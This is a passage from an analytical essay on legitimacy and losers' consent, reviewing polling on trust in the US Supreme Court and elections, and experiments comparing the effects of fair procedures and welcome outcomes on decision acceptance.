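Approval is specific support, and Gibson and Caldeira never claimed that it survives unwelcome rulings. Their view concerns something deeper, which researchers try to measure by asking whether the courts' power should be reduced or whether people can generally trust courts to do the right thing. The parties differ much less over the court's power than over its performance:

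| Attitude | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the judicial branch a great deal or a fair amount (Gallup, September 2025) | 81% | 23% | 58 points |
| Approve of the court's work (Marquette, September 2026) | 71% | 19% | 52 points |
| Think the law mainly motivates the justices (Marquette, July 2026) | 57% | 26% | 31 points |
| Think the court has too much power (Pew, July 2026) | 22% | 43% | 21 points |

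The trust figures are from Gallup (2025), which also reports that 87 per cent of Democrats trusted the judicial branch in 2009. Trust among Americans as a whole was at or near its lowest in September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*).

*Dobbs* affected more than approval of the court. The share of Democrats who told Pew that the court had too much power rose from 40 per cent in January 2022 to 64 per cent in August. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Gibson and Caldeira's view, in which no single decision does much harm to diffuse support.

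But the two attitudes then stopped moving together. The share of Democrats who thought the court too powerful fell from 62 per cent in July 2024 to 43 per cent by August 2025, and stayed there, while the share with a favourable opinion of the court hardly moved, from 24 to 26 per cent. YouGov's *Fewer Democrats and independents say the Supreme Court has too much power* (2025) reports a similar fall among all Americans, from 42 to 26 per cent in about a year. By contrast, PBS NewsHour's *Republicans and independents have warmed on Supreme Court since 2022 abortion ruling* (2025) describes an Associated Press-NORC survey in which concern about the court's power was rising, mostly among Democrats.

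If Pew and YouGov are right, Democrats became less eager to weaken the court while disliking it as much as ever. Their diffuse support may have been recovering on its own, but the timing suggests political self-interest, because Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and a powerful court became one of the few institutions that could stop him. That would fit Bartels and Johnston's finding that people favour limiting courts when it suits their politics. Self-interest still gives losers a reason to keep a court they distrust, since it may later rule against their opponents.

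The evidence from support for particular reforms is also mixed. Conway reports that in September 2026, 89 per cent of Americans favoured enforcing a strict ethics code on the justices, 79 per cent favoured limiting their terms and 53 per cent favoured adding justices. Since only 57 per cent disapproved of the court, at least 22 per cent of adults must both approve of it and want term limits. An ethics code or a fixed term would make the court's design fairer, so wanting one is not a sign of rejecting its authority. Adding justices, however, could change who wins. Support for adding them rose modestly, from 42 per cent in September 2019 to 50 per cent in May 2026 (Marquette Law School, 2026), while approval of the court fell by about 20 points.

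Changes in the court's perceived fairness during the summer of 2026 did not follow the pattern of winning and losing. Between May and July, the share who thought that politics mainly motivates the justices rose by 7 points in both parties, to 43 per cent among Republicans and 74 per cent among Democrats. The rise among Democrats came even though the court had just ruled the way most of them wanted on birthright citizenship.

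City Journal's *Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026) argues that the court's low approval reflects polarization and a general loss of faith in institutions, and so should not count as lost legitimacy. Americans' confidence in the court, at 27 per cent, equalled the average for the 14 institutions Gallup has tracked since 1993. The smaller gap on the court's power also supports this argument, but the jump in 2022 and the low share of Democrats who believe the justices follow the law count against it.

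None of these questions measures whether people would obey a ruling. *A Modest Uptick in Supreme Court Popularity* (Reason, 2026), by a law professor who helped to litigate the tariff case, argues that approval matters because politicians can more safely defy an unpopular court or pack it with new members. On this argument, citizens' own obedience matters less than their willingness to punish a president who disobeys. In Marquette's July survey, 54 per cent said the court was going out of its way to avoid a ruling that Trump might refuse to obey. The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 32 per cent among Republicans.

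An experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, which Robinson and Evans cite, comes closer to measuring behaviour. People who read about a trial whose outcome offended their moral commitments were more likely to call it unfair and to steal a pen the researchers had lent them. This suggests that an offensive verdict can weaken people's respect for rules in general, but stealing a pen is very different from defying a court.

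### Whether readers judge the reasoning by the result

Courts explain their rulings in written opinions, which gives them a chance to persuade losers that the decision was fair. Robinson and Evans tested whether an opinion's style helps them do this. In November 2017 they showed 861 Americans a video of a police chase from a real case in which officers rammed a fleeing driver's car and left him paralysed. Participants then read a news story about a Supreme Court ruling on whether the police had acted lawfully, with an extract from the opinion.

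The researchers randomly varied who won and how the court explained its decision. In the even-handed opinion, the court called the case difficult, said both sides had good arguments, admitted that the winner had exaggerated and said it had deliberated for a long time. In the one-sided opinion, the court called the right outcome obvious, dismissed the loser's account as wrong and claimed that anyone would see the facts the same way. In July 2018, Robinson and Evans repeated the experiment with 1,785 people and a different dispute, about whether a city could shut down a protest outside an abortion clinic.

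People who agreed with the ruling rated the court 20 per cent fairer in the police case and 33 per cent fairer in the clinic case. The even-handed style raised fairness ratings by only 5 per cent in the police case and 3 per cent in the clinic case. Agreement also increased people's support for the courts as institutions, measured with questions modelled on those of Gibson and his colleagues. Style had no detectable effect on that support. In terms of the earlier example, *c* was between four and ten times as large as *b*.

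These ratios probably exaggerate the importance of the result. The researchers assigned who won but could not assign whether participants agreed. They asked about agreement only after participants had read the opinion, so some may have disagreed with the ruling because they found the judge biased. Participants in the police case were randomly assigned a ruling to read, which avoids this problem, and those who read that the police had won gave higher fairness ratings. Most participants preferred a police victory, and the difference disappeared once Robinson and Evans took agreement into account. The result therefore affected perceived fairness, even if the true effect is smaller than 20 per cent.

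The test of style was also fairly weak. On average, participants answered a third of the questions about the opinion's reasoning incorrectly, so many of them had not noticed how the court argued. Among those who had, style had a larger effect on perceived fairness, but still none on support for the courts. It is also unclear whether even-handedness impressed people or one-sidedness put them off, because there was no neutral version. All the opinions came from the same kind of court following the same formal procedure. They differed only in how considerate the judge sounded, which is a small part of designed fairness.

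Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) had also found that laypeople considered rulings unacceptable when they disagreed with them, and suggested that people might object to one-sided reasoning only when they dislike the result. If so, even-handed opinions would matter most to losers, the people a court most needs to persuade. Robinson and Evans found little evidence of this. In the police case, the most liberal participants who disliked the ruling rated the court as fairer if it had been even-handed, but conservatives did not. They found no similar effect in the larger clinic experiment.

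Other research that Robinson and Evans review suggests people do respond to how courts work. Benjamin Woodson found that the public regarded elected state judges as less legitimate than appointed ones, but only in states with highly visible judicial campaigns. Several experiments found that support for a court drops when people hear its decisions described as partisan instead of principled. Veterans who appeared before special courts that acknowledged their military service were more likely to think the decisions fair. The veterans had their own cases and met the judge, whereas the participants in Robinson and Evans's experiments read about strangers in a dispute that divides Americans by identity. Robinson and Evans suggest that fair treatment may matter more in person, and less when a ruling threatens a group's values. A dispute over an AI system's values could resemble either situation,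 depending on whether the people who object take part in the procedure or only read about it.

### When the court itself has changed

Losers sometimes distrust a court because someone has changed it. In Poland, the parliament elected in 2015, led by the Law and Justice party, chose judges for three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled. Large demonstrations followed, mostly by the new government's opponents. In October 2020, the tribunal struck down the legal ground for most of the country's lawful abortions, and far larger protests broke out.

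Poles who rejected the abortion ruling might have objected to its content, to the judges who made it, or to both. It is hard to separate these objections using opinion polls by party, because government supporters were more likely to favour both the ruling and the judges' appointments. But outsiders could check the complaint about the judges without taking a view on abortion. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that a panel including one of the disputed judges was not a tribunal established by law, and in 2023 it also found fault with the composition of the panel in the abortion case. The losers' distrust therefore had a basis in how the panels were composed, even if they first protested for other reasons.

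The 2015 demonstrations took place years before the abortion ruling, which is some evidence that the protesters cared about the tribunal's independence. The evidence is not conclusive, because they could foresee that a tribunal chosen by their political opponents would rule against them. Better evidence would come from people who welcomed the abortion ruling but still objected to how the judges got their seats, much as a quarter of Americans in each party criticised their own side's redistricting.

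The dispute also continued after Law and Justice, which began it, lost power in 2023. The new government, formed by the side that had lost control of the tribunal, stopped publishing its rulings on the ground that a defect in its design meant it was no longer a lawful court.

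## Experiments that separate a fair procedure from a welcome result

It is hard to distinguish people's judgments of a procedure from their reactions to its result using surveys, as the 2026 midterms showed. An experimenter can separate the two by giving some people a fair procedure and an unwelcome result, and others an unfair procedure and a welcome result. Such experiments are the most direct test of premise 2, that winning matters a lot compared with the quality of the procedure.

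### The fair process effect

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair. This is the *fair process effect*, and the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler are among its best-known proponents. Suppose a city introduces a congestion charge that a driver opposed. If the council let her speak, applied the same rules to both sides and treated her politely, she may think the hearing was fair and pay without much resentment. Researchers call these three qualities voice, consistency and dignity. One explanation for their effect is that people take a fair hearing as a sign that the authority respects them and deserves their trust.

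Tyler concluded that authorities should act in ways that lead people to judge their procedures fair. Others worried that a government could use a pleasant hearing to get people to accept a bad decision.

A weakness of much of the evidence for the effect is that people may judge a procedure by whether they like the result. Suppose the city surveys 50 supporters and 50 opponents of the charge after a single public hearing. All the supporters call the hearing fair and accept the charge, while all the opponents call it a sham and reject the charge. Perceived fairness then predicts acceptance perfectly, although everyone had the same hearing. The opponents may be calling it a sham because they lost, in which case a better hearing would not have changed their answers.

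Researchers can separate the effect of a fair procedure from that of a welcome result by varying the procedure itself, but few had done so by 2016. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) begins with a review of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 of the articles reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

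### How a result and a procedure lead to acceptance

Making a procedure fairer can increase acceptance of a decision only if it leads people to think the procedure was fair and that belief makes them more willing to accept the decision. If either effect is weak, improving the procedure does little to increase acceptance.

The result can affect acceptance in two ways. People who get what they want may rate the procedure as fairer, which makes them more willing to accept the decision. They may also accept it because they like it, whatever they think of the procedure. An opponent of a congestion charge, for example, could consider the hearing on it fair and still refuse to pay.

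If researchers can estimate the strength of each step, they can calculate the total effects:

effect of procedure = (procedure on perceived fairness × perceived fairness on acceptance) + any direct effect

effect of result = (result on perceived fairness × perceived fairness on acceptance) + direct effect

In one experiment, Esaiasson and colleagues recruited travellers at Gothenburg's central station and asked them to imagine a decision on whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. Some read that citizens had decided in a referendum, others that expert administrators had. On scales from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 and getting the preferred result raised it by 0.196. A person who rated the procedure at the top of the fairness scale was 0.378 more willing to accept the decision than one who rated it at the bottom. The calculations are therefore:

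effect of a referendum = 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 = 0.097

effect of a welcome result = 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397

The referendum did more than a welcome result to make the decision seem fair, but a welcome result had an effect on acceptance four times as large as the referendum did. Most of that effect was direct (0.323) and didn't depend on what people thought of the procedure.

### Twenty-seven comparisons in Sweden

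The Gothenburg experiment was one of 27 comparisons the researchers drew from 12 rounds of data collection. In 18 of the comparisons, participants read about an imaginary decision, as the travellers did. Most participants were high school pupils, but some were teachers or political science students. The researchers first asked participants which decision they preferred. In most of these experiments, they then randomly assigned both the procedure and the decision, so chance determined who got what they wanted.

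The other nine comparisons involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each and had them choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a class celebration. Each class discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, then decided by a randomly assigned procedure. In every experiment, participants then rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision", both on seven-point scales.

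Fifteen comparisons tested who should decide, setting a direct vote against a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other 12 kept the same kind of decision-maker and varied the details. For example, some pupils could speak before an expert decided and others could not, and some read about a calm public debate and others about a spiteful one. Averaging the published estimates gives these effects, on scales from 0 to 1:

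| What the researchers varied | Procedure on perceived fairness | Result on perceived fairness | Procedure on acceptance | Result on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided (15 comparisons) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| How they decided (12 comparisons) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

These are simple averages of comparisons that sometimes share participants, so the second decimal place means little. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the result's effect on acceptance as about twice the procedure's, but their estimates show a much larger difference. The result had a significant effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, while the procedure had one in only seven.

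Changing who decided affected perceived fairness almost as much as changing the result did. Changing the details of a procedure usually mattered much less. Letting pupils speak before an expert decided raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but had no detectable effect on acceptance. Letting them discuss the options before a direct vote had no detectable effect on either, perhaps because the vote already gave them a say.

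Some of the 12 variations had no obviously fairer side, which pulls the average effect of procedure towards zero. One pair compared representatives chosen by lot with elected ones. Choosing by lot apparently lowered the perceived fairness of an imaginary decision by 0.13, but in real classrooms the difference was small and could have been due to chance. People may therefore see an assembly chosen by lot, like the one imagined earlier for assisted dying, as no fairer than an elected body.

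The researchers repeated the test with 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes, this time on a local ban on begging, then a national controversy. Participants rated a referendum as fairer than a decision by the local council, by 0.12, but holding a referendum increased their acceptance by only 0.02, which could be due to chance. Getting the result they wanted increased acceptance by 0.42. A second set of questions, including one about whether people would follow or oppose the decision, produced much the same pattern.

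The answer for premise 2 therefore depends on what people are judging. Winning clearly matters more than procedure to whether they accept a decision, but the two are much closer in how they affect whether people think it was fair. A gap of 0.33 in acceptance, roughly the average here, is two points on the original seven-point scale. If winners averaged 6, losers would average 4, which is the midpoint and some way from refusal. The published estimates do not include the winners' and losers' averages, so they cannot show how many losers were unwilling to comply.

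Estimates of the separate steps are also less reliable than estimates of the total effects. The researchers could randomly assign a procedure and a result, but not people's belief that the procedure was fair. Someone who has already decided to accept a result may call the procedure fair to justify accepting it. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that perceived fairness and acceptance probably influence each other.

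### A rigged vote and a clean one

One classroom experiment compared a neutral procedure with a plainly biased one. Pupils voted on what to do with a sum of money. In some classes the vote stood, and in others the experimenters favored the losing option by making everyone vote again. The neutral procedure raised acceptance by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a welcome result raised it by 0.249. These effects equal about 0.8 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

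Suppose pupils who disliked the result of a biased vote had an average acceptance of 3.0. That starting value is invented, but the differences between the cells come from the experiment:

| | Unwelcome result | Welcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased vote | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Neutral vote | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Pupils were more willing to accept a welcome result from a biased vote than an unwelcome result from a neutral one, which fits the pessimistic argument. But a neutral vote still raised acceptance among losers by 0.8 points, about half as much as winning would have. If people withdraw their consent when their acceptance falls below, say, 3.5, the average loser would still consent after a neutral vote but not after a biased one.

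This is the largest effect of procedure in any of the classroom experiments, but the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers assigned procedures to whole classes, so the 210 pupils provided few independent tests of the procedure. The pupils' votes also helped decide who won, whereas chance decided this in the imaginary decisions. A pupil on the losing side of a neutral vote learned that most classmates disagreed, which may have made the result easier or harder to accept.

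Even the biased vote lowered perceived fairness by only about 0.6 points out of seven. The pupils may not have cared much about a class celebration, or may have seen a second vote as a chance to reconsider. An official who openly threw away ballots would presumably provoke a stronger reaction.

### Comparing participation with what governments already do

In 25 of the 27 Swedish comparisons, the result affected how fair people thought the procedure was. Political experience does not seem to remove this bias. Esaiasson and Öhberg (2020) found in *The moment you decide, you divide* that politicians' judgments of fairness were more self-serving than citizens' judgments. This may be because politicians care more about the results. But politicians also negotiate political procedures and tell their supporters whether a defeat was fair, so their bias could do more damage than the same bias among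 voters.

Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also casts doubt on whether giving people a say makes them accept decisions. In two survey experiments with members of the general public, people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the view that citizens prefer to be involved in decisions as little as possible. That claim goes further than the finding, since people may value having a say even if it doesn't make them happier about losing.

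Werner and Marien (2022) argue in *Process vs. Outcome* that much of this criticism judges participation by the wrong standard. In an ideal democracy, losers would consider a fair procedure just as fair as winners do. Referendums and other participatory procedures fall short of that ideal because winners rate them as fairer than losers do. Decisions by elected representatives, which participation would replace, fall short in the same way. Even if the winner-loser gap is equally wide under both, losers may still consider the participatory procedure fairer than the representative one.

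Werner and Marien compared participatory and representative procedures in 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants in all. In all 12, participants considered the participatory procedures fairer, including when the result went against them. The first experiment in *Process vs. Outcome* involved a serious decision, using a film that asked Dutch participants to imagine a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality.

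This result contradicts the earlier Swedish research less than it may seem. Esaiasson and colleagues also found, in 13 of 15 comparisons, that people thought direct votes were fairer. The effect did not depend on whether people won or lost, so losers must have thought so too. The two teams differ mainly in emphasis. Werner and Marien show that organisers can improve losers' opinion of a procedure, while Esaiasson and colleagues show that this improvement may do little to make losers accept a decision.

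The argument against procedural agreement assumes that losers will call the procedure unfair however well it is run, and these experiments count against that assumption. But they also suggest that even losers who call a procedure fair may resist its result because they dislike it. Premise 4 omits this possibility because it covers only people who withdraw their consent after judging the procedure unfair.

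### When the procedure mattered more

An experiment in Portugal had the opposite result from most of the Swedish experiments. For *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril surveyed 939 people in the summer of 2017, shortly before local elections. They asked them to imagine that their mayor had to choose between restoring run-down historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, so people who preferred that option were the winners.

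Some participants read that the mayor had let citizens speak at a public meeting, while others read that the mayor had decided immediately behind closed doors. In a second comparison, the mayor consulted either independent experts or only local politicians from the mayor's own party. In a third, the mayor either published the relevant documents before the decision or released them only afterwards and on request.

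The researchers then measured satisfaction with the mayor's office. Their estimates are in standard deviations, so they are not directly comparable with the Swedish ones, but the relative sizes of the effects are informative:

| What varied | Effect of the fairer procedure | Effect of a welcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to speak | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Impartial advice | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Published documents | 0.48 | 0.20 |

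The procedure mattered about twice as much as the result. It also mattered more than the result for whether participants felt inclined to vote for the mayor. In the experiment on citizens' chance to speak, the result did not detectably change how fair participants thought the decision was.

The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A mayor who hides documents has behaved badly whatever the decision, so people could reasonably think less of the mayor and still accept the decision. The Portuguese participants also had little to be upset about, since both options would benefit the town. Because the decision was always the same, winners differed from losers in what they had wanted beforehand, and perhaps in other ways.

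The choice of procedures probably matters as well. Every experiment compares a complete win with a complete loss, but the contrast between procedures varies. The Portuguese experiments compared openness with secrecy, while the Swedish ones mostly compared two respectable procedures, such as a referendum and a vote by an elected council. A small effect of procedure is unsurprising if neither procedure is bad. The classroom experiment with the biased vote supports this explanation, since it found a much larger effect on acceptance than most of the other Swedish comparisons.

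So whether premise 2 holds depends on the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to a "decent democratic authority", which they think has little to gain from improving how it makes decisions. An authority that decides in secret or favours its friends may have much more to gain. For people who want to agree on a procedure, avoiding serious unfairness is probably worth more effort than refining a procedure that is already decent.

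### Whether a fair procedure helps losers most

As far as the researchers could tell, the neutral classroom vote raised acceptance equally among winners and losers. A 1996 review by the psychologists Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld offers a more hopeful possibility. They found that procedure mattered most to people who got a bad result. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the procedure depends on the result. It also means that people care less about the result when the procedure is fair.

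Suppose a neutral vote in the classroom had raised acceptance by 1.3 points among losers but only 0.3 among winners. Losers' acceptance would then rise from 3.0 to 4.3 and winners' from 4.5 to 4.8, shrinking the gap from 1.5 points to 0.5. Without such an interaction, a fair procedure raises acceptance equally in both groups and leaves the gap unchanged.

Fair procedures plausibly matter more to losers than to winners. People who got what they wanted have little reason to ask how the decision was made, whereas losers may want to know whether the authority will treat them decently next time. Such a pattern would also be very useful, since fair procedures would help most with the people whose consent is in doubt.

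Experiments on political decisions have offered little support for the idea that a fair procedure matters most to people who dislike the result. Esaiasson and colleagues found no such interaction, and Robinson and Evans found little evidence that even-handed court opinions were most persuasive to people who disliked the ruling. Magalhães and Abril found the expected pattern in all three of their comparisons, but it was statistically significant only for published documents, and barely so. They also cite four earlier studies of political support, two of which found the interaction.

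Another problem is that their test examined whether the result mattered less to people who thought the decision was fair, rather than to people who read about a fair procedure. As with the congestion charge, those beliefs may themselves depend on the result. An interaction can also appear because the rating scale has an upper limit. If winners already rate a decision 6.5 out of 7, a better procedure can hardly raise their score, so it will seem to help losers more even if it affects both groups equally.

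Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding may hold better where an authority deals with one person at a time. Most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about one person, such as whether to grant someone a building permit. The applicant meets the official and learns something about how the official sees her, while a taxpayer who reads that parliament has raised the sales tax learns much less about her standing.

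### A voting rule that leaves fewer losers

So far, the number of winners and losers has depended mostly on people's preferences, but some procedures also change how many people lose. In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of turning these votes into a list of projects.

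The usual method, the Greedy rule, funds the project with the most votes, then the next most popular one that fits the remaining budget, and so on. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supported. It funds a project if its supporters' shares cover the cost.

Suppose 100 voters have 100 francs to spend. Sixty of them support ten cycling projects, the other 40 support ten playground projects, and each project costs 10 francs. The Greedy rule funds the projects with the most votes first, so the cycling projects, with 60 votes each, take the entire budget. Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, so the cycling supporters' 60 francs pay for six cycling projects and the playground supporters' 40 francs pay for four playgrounds.

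Yang and colleagues asked 180 university students in Zurich to vote on 24 fictional projects. They then showed the students two lists of winning projects, one produced by the Greedy rule and one by Equal Shares, labelled only Method A and Method B. The students rated the Greedy result 2.99 out of 5 for fairness and the Equal Shares result 3.61.

Under the Greedy rule, students thought the result fairer if it funded more of the projects they had voted for. The correlation was weak (0.21) but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Under Equal Shares, the correlation was 0.02 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.78). Students were still more satisfied with the Equal Shares result if it funded more of the projects they had voted for, so they seem to have distinguished between liking a result and thinking it fair.

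The evidence for this result is limited. Two correlations may not differ significantly even when only one of them is significant. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 14. The students also gave their first ratings to lists of projects before they knew how either rule worked, so those ratings concerned the fairness of a result more than the fairness of a procedure.

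In a later step of the experiment, which tested the procedure more directly, the researchers explained to one group of students how the two rules worked. On a scale from −2 to 2, that group's fairness rating for Equal Shares rose from 0.54 to 1.03, while its rating for the Greedy rule hardly changed, from 0.11 to 0.16. Only 49 per cent of the group said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87 per cent for the Greedy rule, so people can apparently appreciate a procedure's principle without fully understanding how it works.

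The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 to divide 50,000 francs. The rule funded 17 projects, while the Greedy rule would have funded seven, and every district got some of the money. Equal Shares has this advantage only when there is something to divide. A presidential election has a single winner, and a court cannot divide its ruling between parties who disagree about whether there should be a ban at all.

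### From a classroom to a country

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision and predict their reaction, which they may have exaggerated. In two of the Swedish experiments, pupils imagined choosing between charity and a class celebration, and getting the result they wanted raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53. In the nine comparisons where classes really had the money, the effect ranged from 0.11 to 0.36 and averaged 0.21. The imaginary versions included only 57 and 65 pupils, but losing seems to have been easier to accept when the decision was real. The pupils making real decisions had just discussed the choice with classmates they would see again the next day.

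This suggests that imaginary decisions are a poor guide to how far losers will go in resisting a result, because people can say "I would not comply" on a questionnaire without consequence. But it doesn't make procedures more important by comparison. In the real classrooms, the average effect of the procedure on acceptance was only 0.02.

National decisions usually matter much more to people than a class celebration, so procedure might affect acceptance even less on abortion or immigration than it did in the classroom experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues cite research by Linda Skitka suggesting that procedural fairness matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the result, although other psychologists dispute this. They also cite experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedures made no difference when the issue was important to participants.

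Fair procedures may also have benefits that a study of a single decision would miss. If an authority treats people fairly for 20 years, they may come to trust it and therefore accept decisions they dislike. Esaiasson and colleagues consider this possible, but they measured acceptance immediately after one decision. Their participants also did not have to consider their chance of winning next time, which is the loser's main reason to comply in Przeworski's model.

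It is much easier to tell whether a procedure was fair in these experiments than in politics. A participant who reads that the mayor published every document has no reason to doubt it, and pupils can see whether somebody makes them vote again. Voters in a national election cannot watch the whole count, and a defeated candidate may tell them it was crooked. An honest procedure can reassure losers only if they believe it was honest, and most Republicans did not believe that about the 2020 American election after it was held.

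## Whether expected results shape trust before the decision

People have to agree on a procedure before they know what it will decide. According to Premise 3, those who expect to lose already think it unfair at that stage. American pre-election polls are an imperfect test of this premise. One party often has better prospects than the other, but the expected winner is only one of several things that affect how far people trust a coming election.

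### Expected winners, office and warnings

Supporters of the party in office may trust the next election because their side runs the government that could interfere with it. Leaders may also lower their supporters' trust by warning that the other side is planning to cheat. These influences often coincide. If a popular president praises the electoral system while heading for re-election, his supporters may trust it because he praises it, because their side runs the government, or because they expect to win, and a poll can't show which reason matters.

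Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans four times how confident they were that the coming November election would be fair and accurate. The last column shows how each contest looked in public polls and forecasts at the time.

| Survey | Republicans confident | Democrats confident | President | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 75% | 46% | Trump | Biden ahead in national polls |
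| August 2022 | 46% | 81% | Biden | Republicans favourites for the House |
| July 2024 | 47% | 77% | Biden | Trump narrowly ahead in national polls |
| July 2026 | 55% | 58% | Trump | Democrats favourites for the House |

Which party was likely to win does not explain these figures well. In the first three surveys, the party with the better prospects trusted the election less. Between 2022 and 2026, Democrats' confidence fell by 23 points although their prospects improved, and Republicans' confidence rose by 9 points although their prospects worsened. An AP-NORC poll of registered voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (2026), shows changes in the same directions. The share with high confidence in the count fell from 75 to 55 per cent among Democrats and rose from 26 to 38 per cent among Republicans.

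However, polls may be a poor guide to what each party's supporters expected. Presidents usually win re-election, and many Republicans probably thought in April 2020 that Trump would too. Pew's question did not cover who respondents expected to win.

Holding office explains the first three surveys better, since the president's party was more confident each time, but it doesn't explain the fourth. Trump was president in both April 2020 and July 2026, yet Republican confidence was 20 points lower in 2026 and Democratic confidence was 12 points higher. The pandemic probably explains some of the Democrats' low confidence in 2020, when 80 per cent of them thought it was likely to disrupt voting significantly.

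Pew also asked whether everyone who wanted to vote would be able to. Between 83 and 87 per cent of Republicans were confident of this in all four surveys, whoever was president. Among Democrats the share was 43 per cent in 2020, rose to 66 and then 71 per cent under Biden, and fell to 53 per cent after Trump's return. Who holds the presidency may therefore affect confidence mostly when people have a particular fear about what their opponents would do with it.

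### What leaders said

Comparing 2018 with 2020 comes closer to isolating the effect of leaders' warnings. Pew Research Center (2022) reports that 87 per cent of Republican voters expected a well-run election in October 2018, but only 50 per cent did in October 2020. Trump was president and forecasters favoured the Democrats both times, for the House in 2018 and for the presidency in 2020. Trump's attacks on mail ballots are therefore a likely cause of the drop, though the growth of voting by mail may have contributed. In 2020, 92 per cent of Republicans were still confident in votes cast in person.

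By October 2022 that figure was 79 per cent, and the share of Republican voters who were *very* confident about in-person votes had fallen from 48 to 26 per cent. Among Republicans with very warm feelings towards Trump, 49 per cent expected the midterms to be well run, compared with 67 per cent of those with neutral or cold feelings. Both groups supported the same party, so its chance of winning the House and whether it held office can't easily explain the difference. But people who already distrusted institutions may have been more drawn to Trump, in which case his claims would explain less of the difference.

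In 2026 leaders of both parties gave their supporters reasons to worry. Trump alleged widespread fraud and noncitizen voting, while Democrats warned that he would interfere. Thad Kousser told the Los Angeles Times that people were following "different signals from their leaders". So although supporters of the two parties were almost equally confident, they had different fears. In a separate Pew survey that April, 77 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats said elections were at least somewhat good at not keeping eligible voters out. Only 37 per cent of Republicans, but 79 per cent of Democrats, said the same about not letting ineligible people vote. These opinions have hardly changed since 2018, although the presidency has changed hands twice. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S*, describes a similar division a month before the midterms.

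### Polls closer to the vote

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57 per cent of Democrats expected their party to win the House, while only 38 per cent of Republicans expected to keep it, according to The Pulse of NH's *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted*. Yet 70 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans were confident that the election would be fair and accurate, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans were confident that the count would be accurate.

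As premise 3 predicts, the less hopeful party was less trusting, but only slightly. Trump's presidency may have kept Republicans' trust higher and hidden a larger effect. Comparing Republicans who expected to win with Republicans who expected to lose would avoid this problem, because both groups had the same party in office.

In surveys by Kousser and colleagues just before the 2024 presidential election, Democrats were 35 points more likely than Republicans to trust the vote count, even though the candidates were nearly level in the polls. Expectations of winning could have caused that gap only if Democrats were far more hopeful than the polls justified. The gap closed within days of Trump's victory, so learning the result affected trust beyond any effect of anticipating it.

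Before the 2016 US presidential election, Trump's supporters heard that the system was rigged, and then their candidate won. *It's Largely a Rigged System* found that the usual boost in trust from winning reduced the effect of those warnings. People who sound unwilling to trust a procedure beforehand may therefore be content with it if it favours them.

### Voters who were surprised

Some surveys ask voters who they expect to win, so researchers don't have to infer each voter's expectation from the polls. *Suspicious Minds* (Mongrain 2023) uses American surveys of this kind, taken before six presidential elections. Its theory comes from consumer research, which holds that a bad meal annoys a diner more if she expected a good one. Applied to elections, the theory predicts that losers who expected to win will trust the election less than losers who expected to lose, and that winners who expected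 to lose will be especially pleased.

Mongrain counted people as surprised if they had forecast the wrong winner or said they didn't know. He found clear differences in how fair they thought the election or the vote count was in three of the six elections:

| Election | Scale | Surprised losers compared with other losers | Surprised winners compared with other winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 points | −0.42 | −0.53 |
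| 2012 | 4 points | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| 2020 | 4 points | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The losers behaved as the theory predicts in those years, but winners who were pleasantly surprised had less trust, the opposite of what it predicts. Satisfaction with democracy, a broader judgment, hardly depended on surprise.

The lack of a clear effect in 2016 is limited evidence against one, because Mongrain had few unsurprised losers to compare with the rest. Only about a third of respondents foresaw Trump's victory, and the Democrats among them made up less than 4.5 per cent of the sample. In 2000, interviewers asked about fairness while the result was still in dispute.

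The 2020 survey also asked people beforehand how accurately they thought officials would count the votes. After adjusting for those answers, Mongrain still found that surprised losers rated the count about 0.52 points lower than other losers. The difference was 0.88 points among losers who had expected an easy victory or an easy defeat, and 0.35 among those who had expected a close race. He attributes the unusual reaction in 2020 to Trump, who told his supporters that he would win easily and that a Biden victory would prove cheating.

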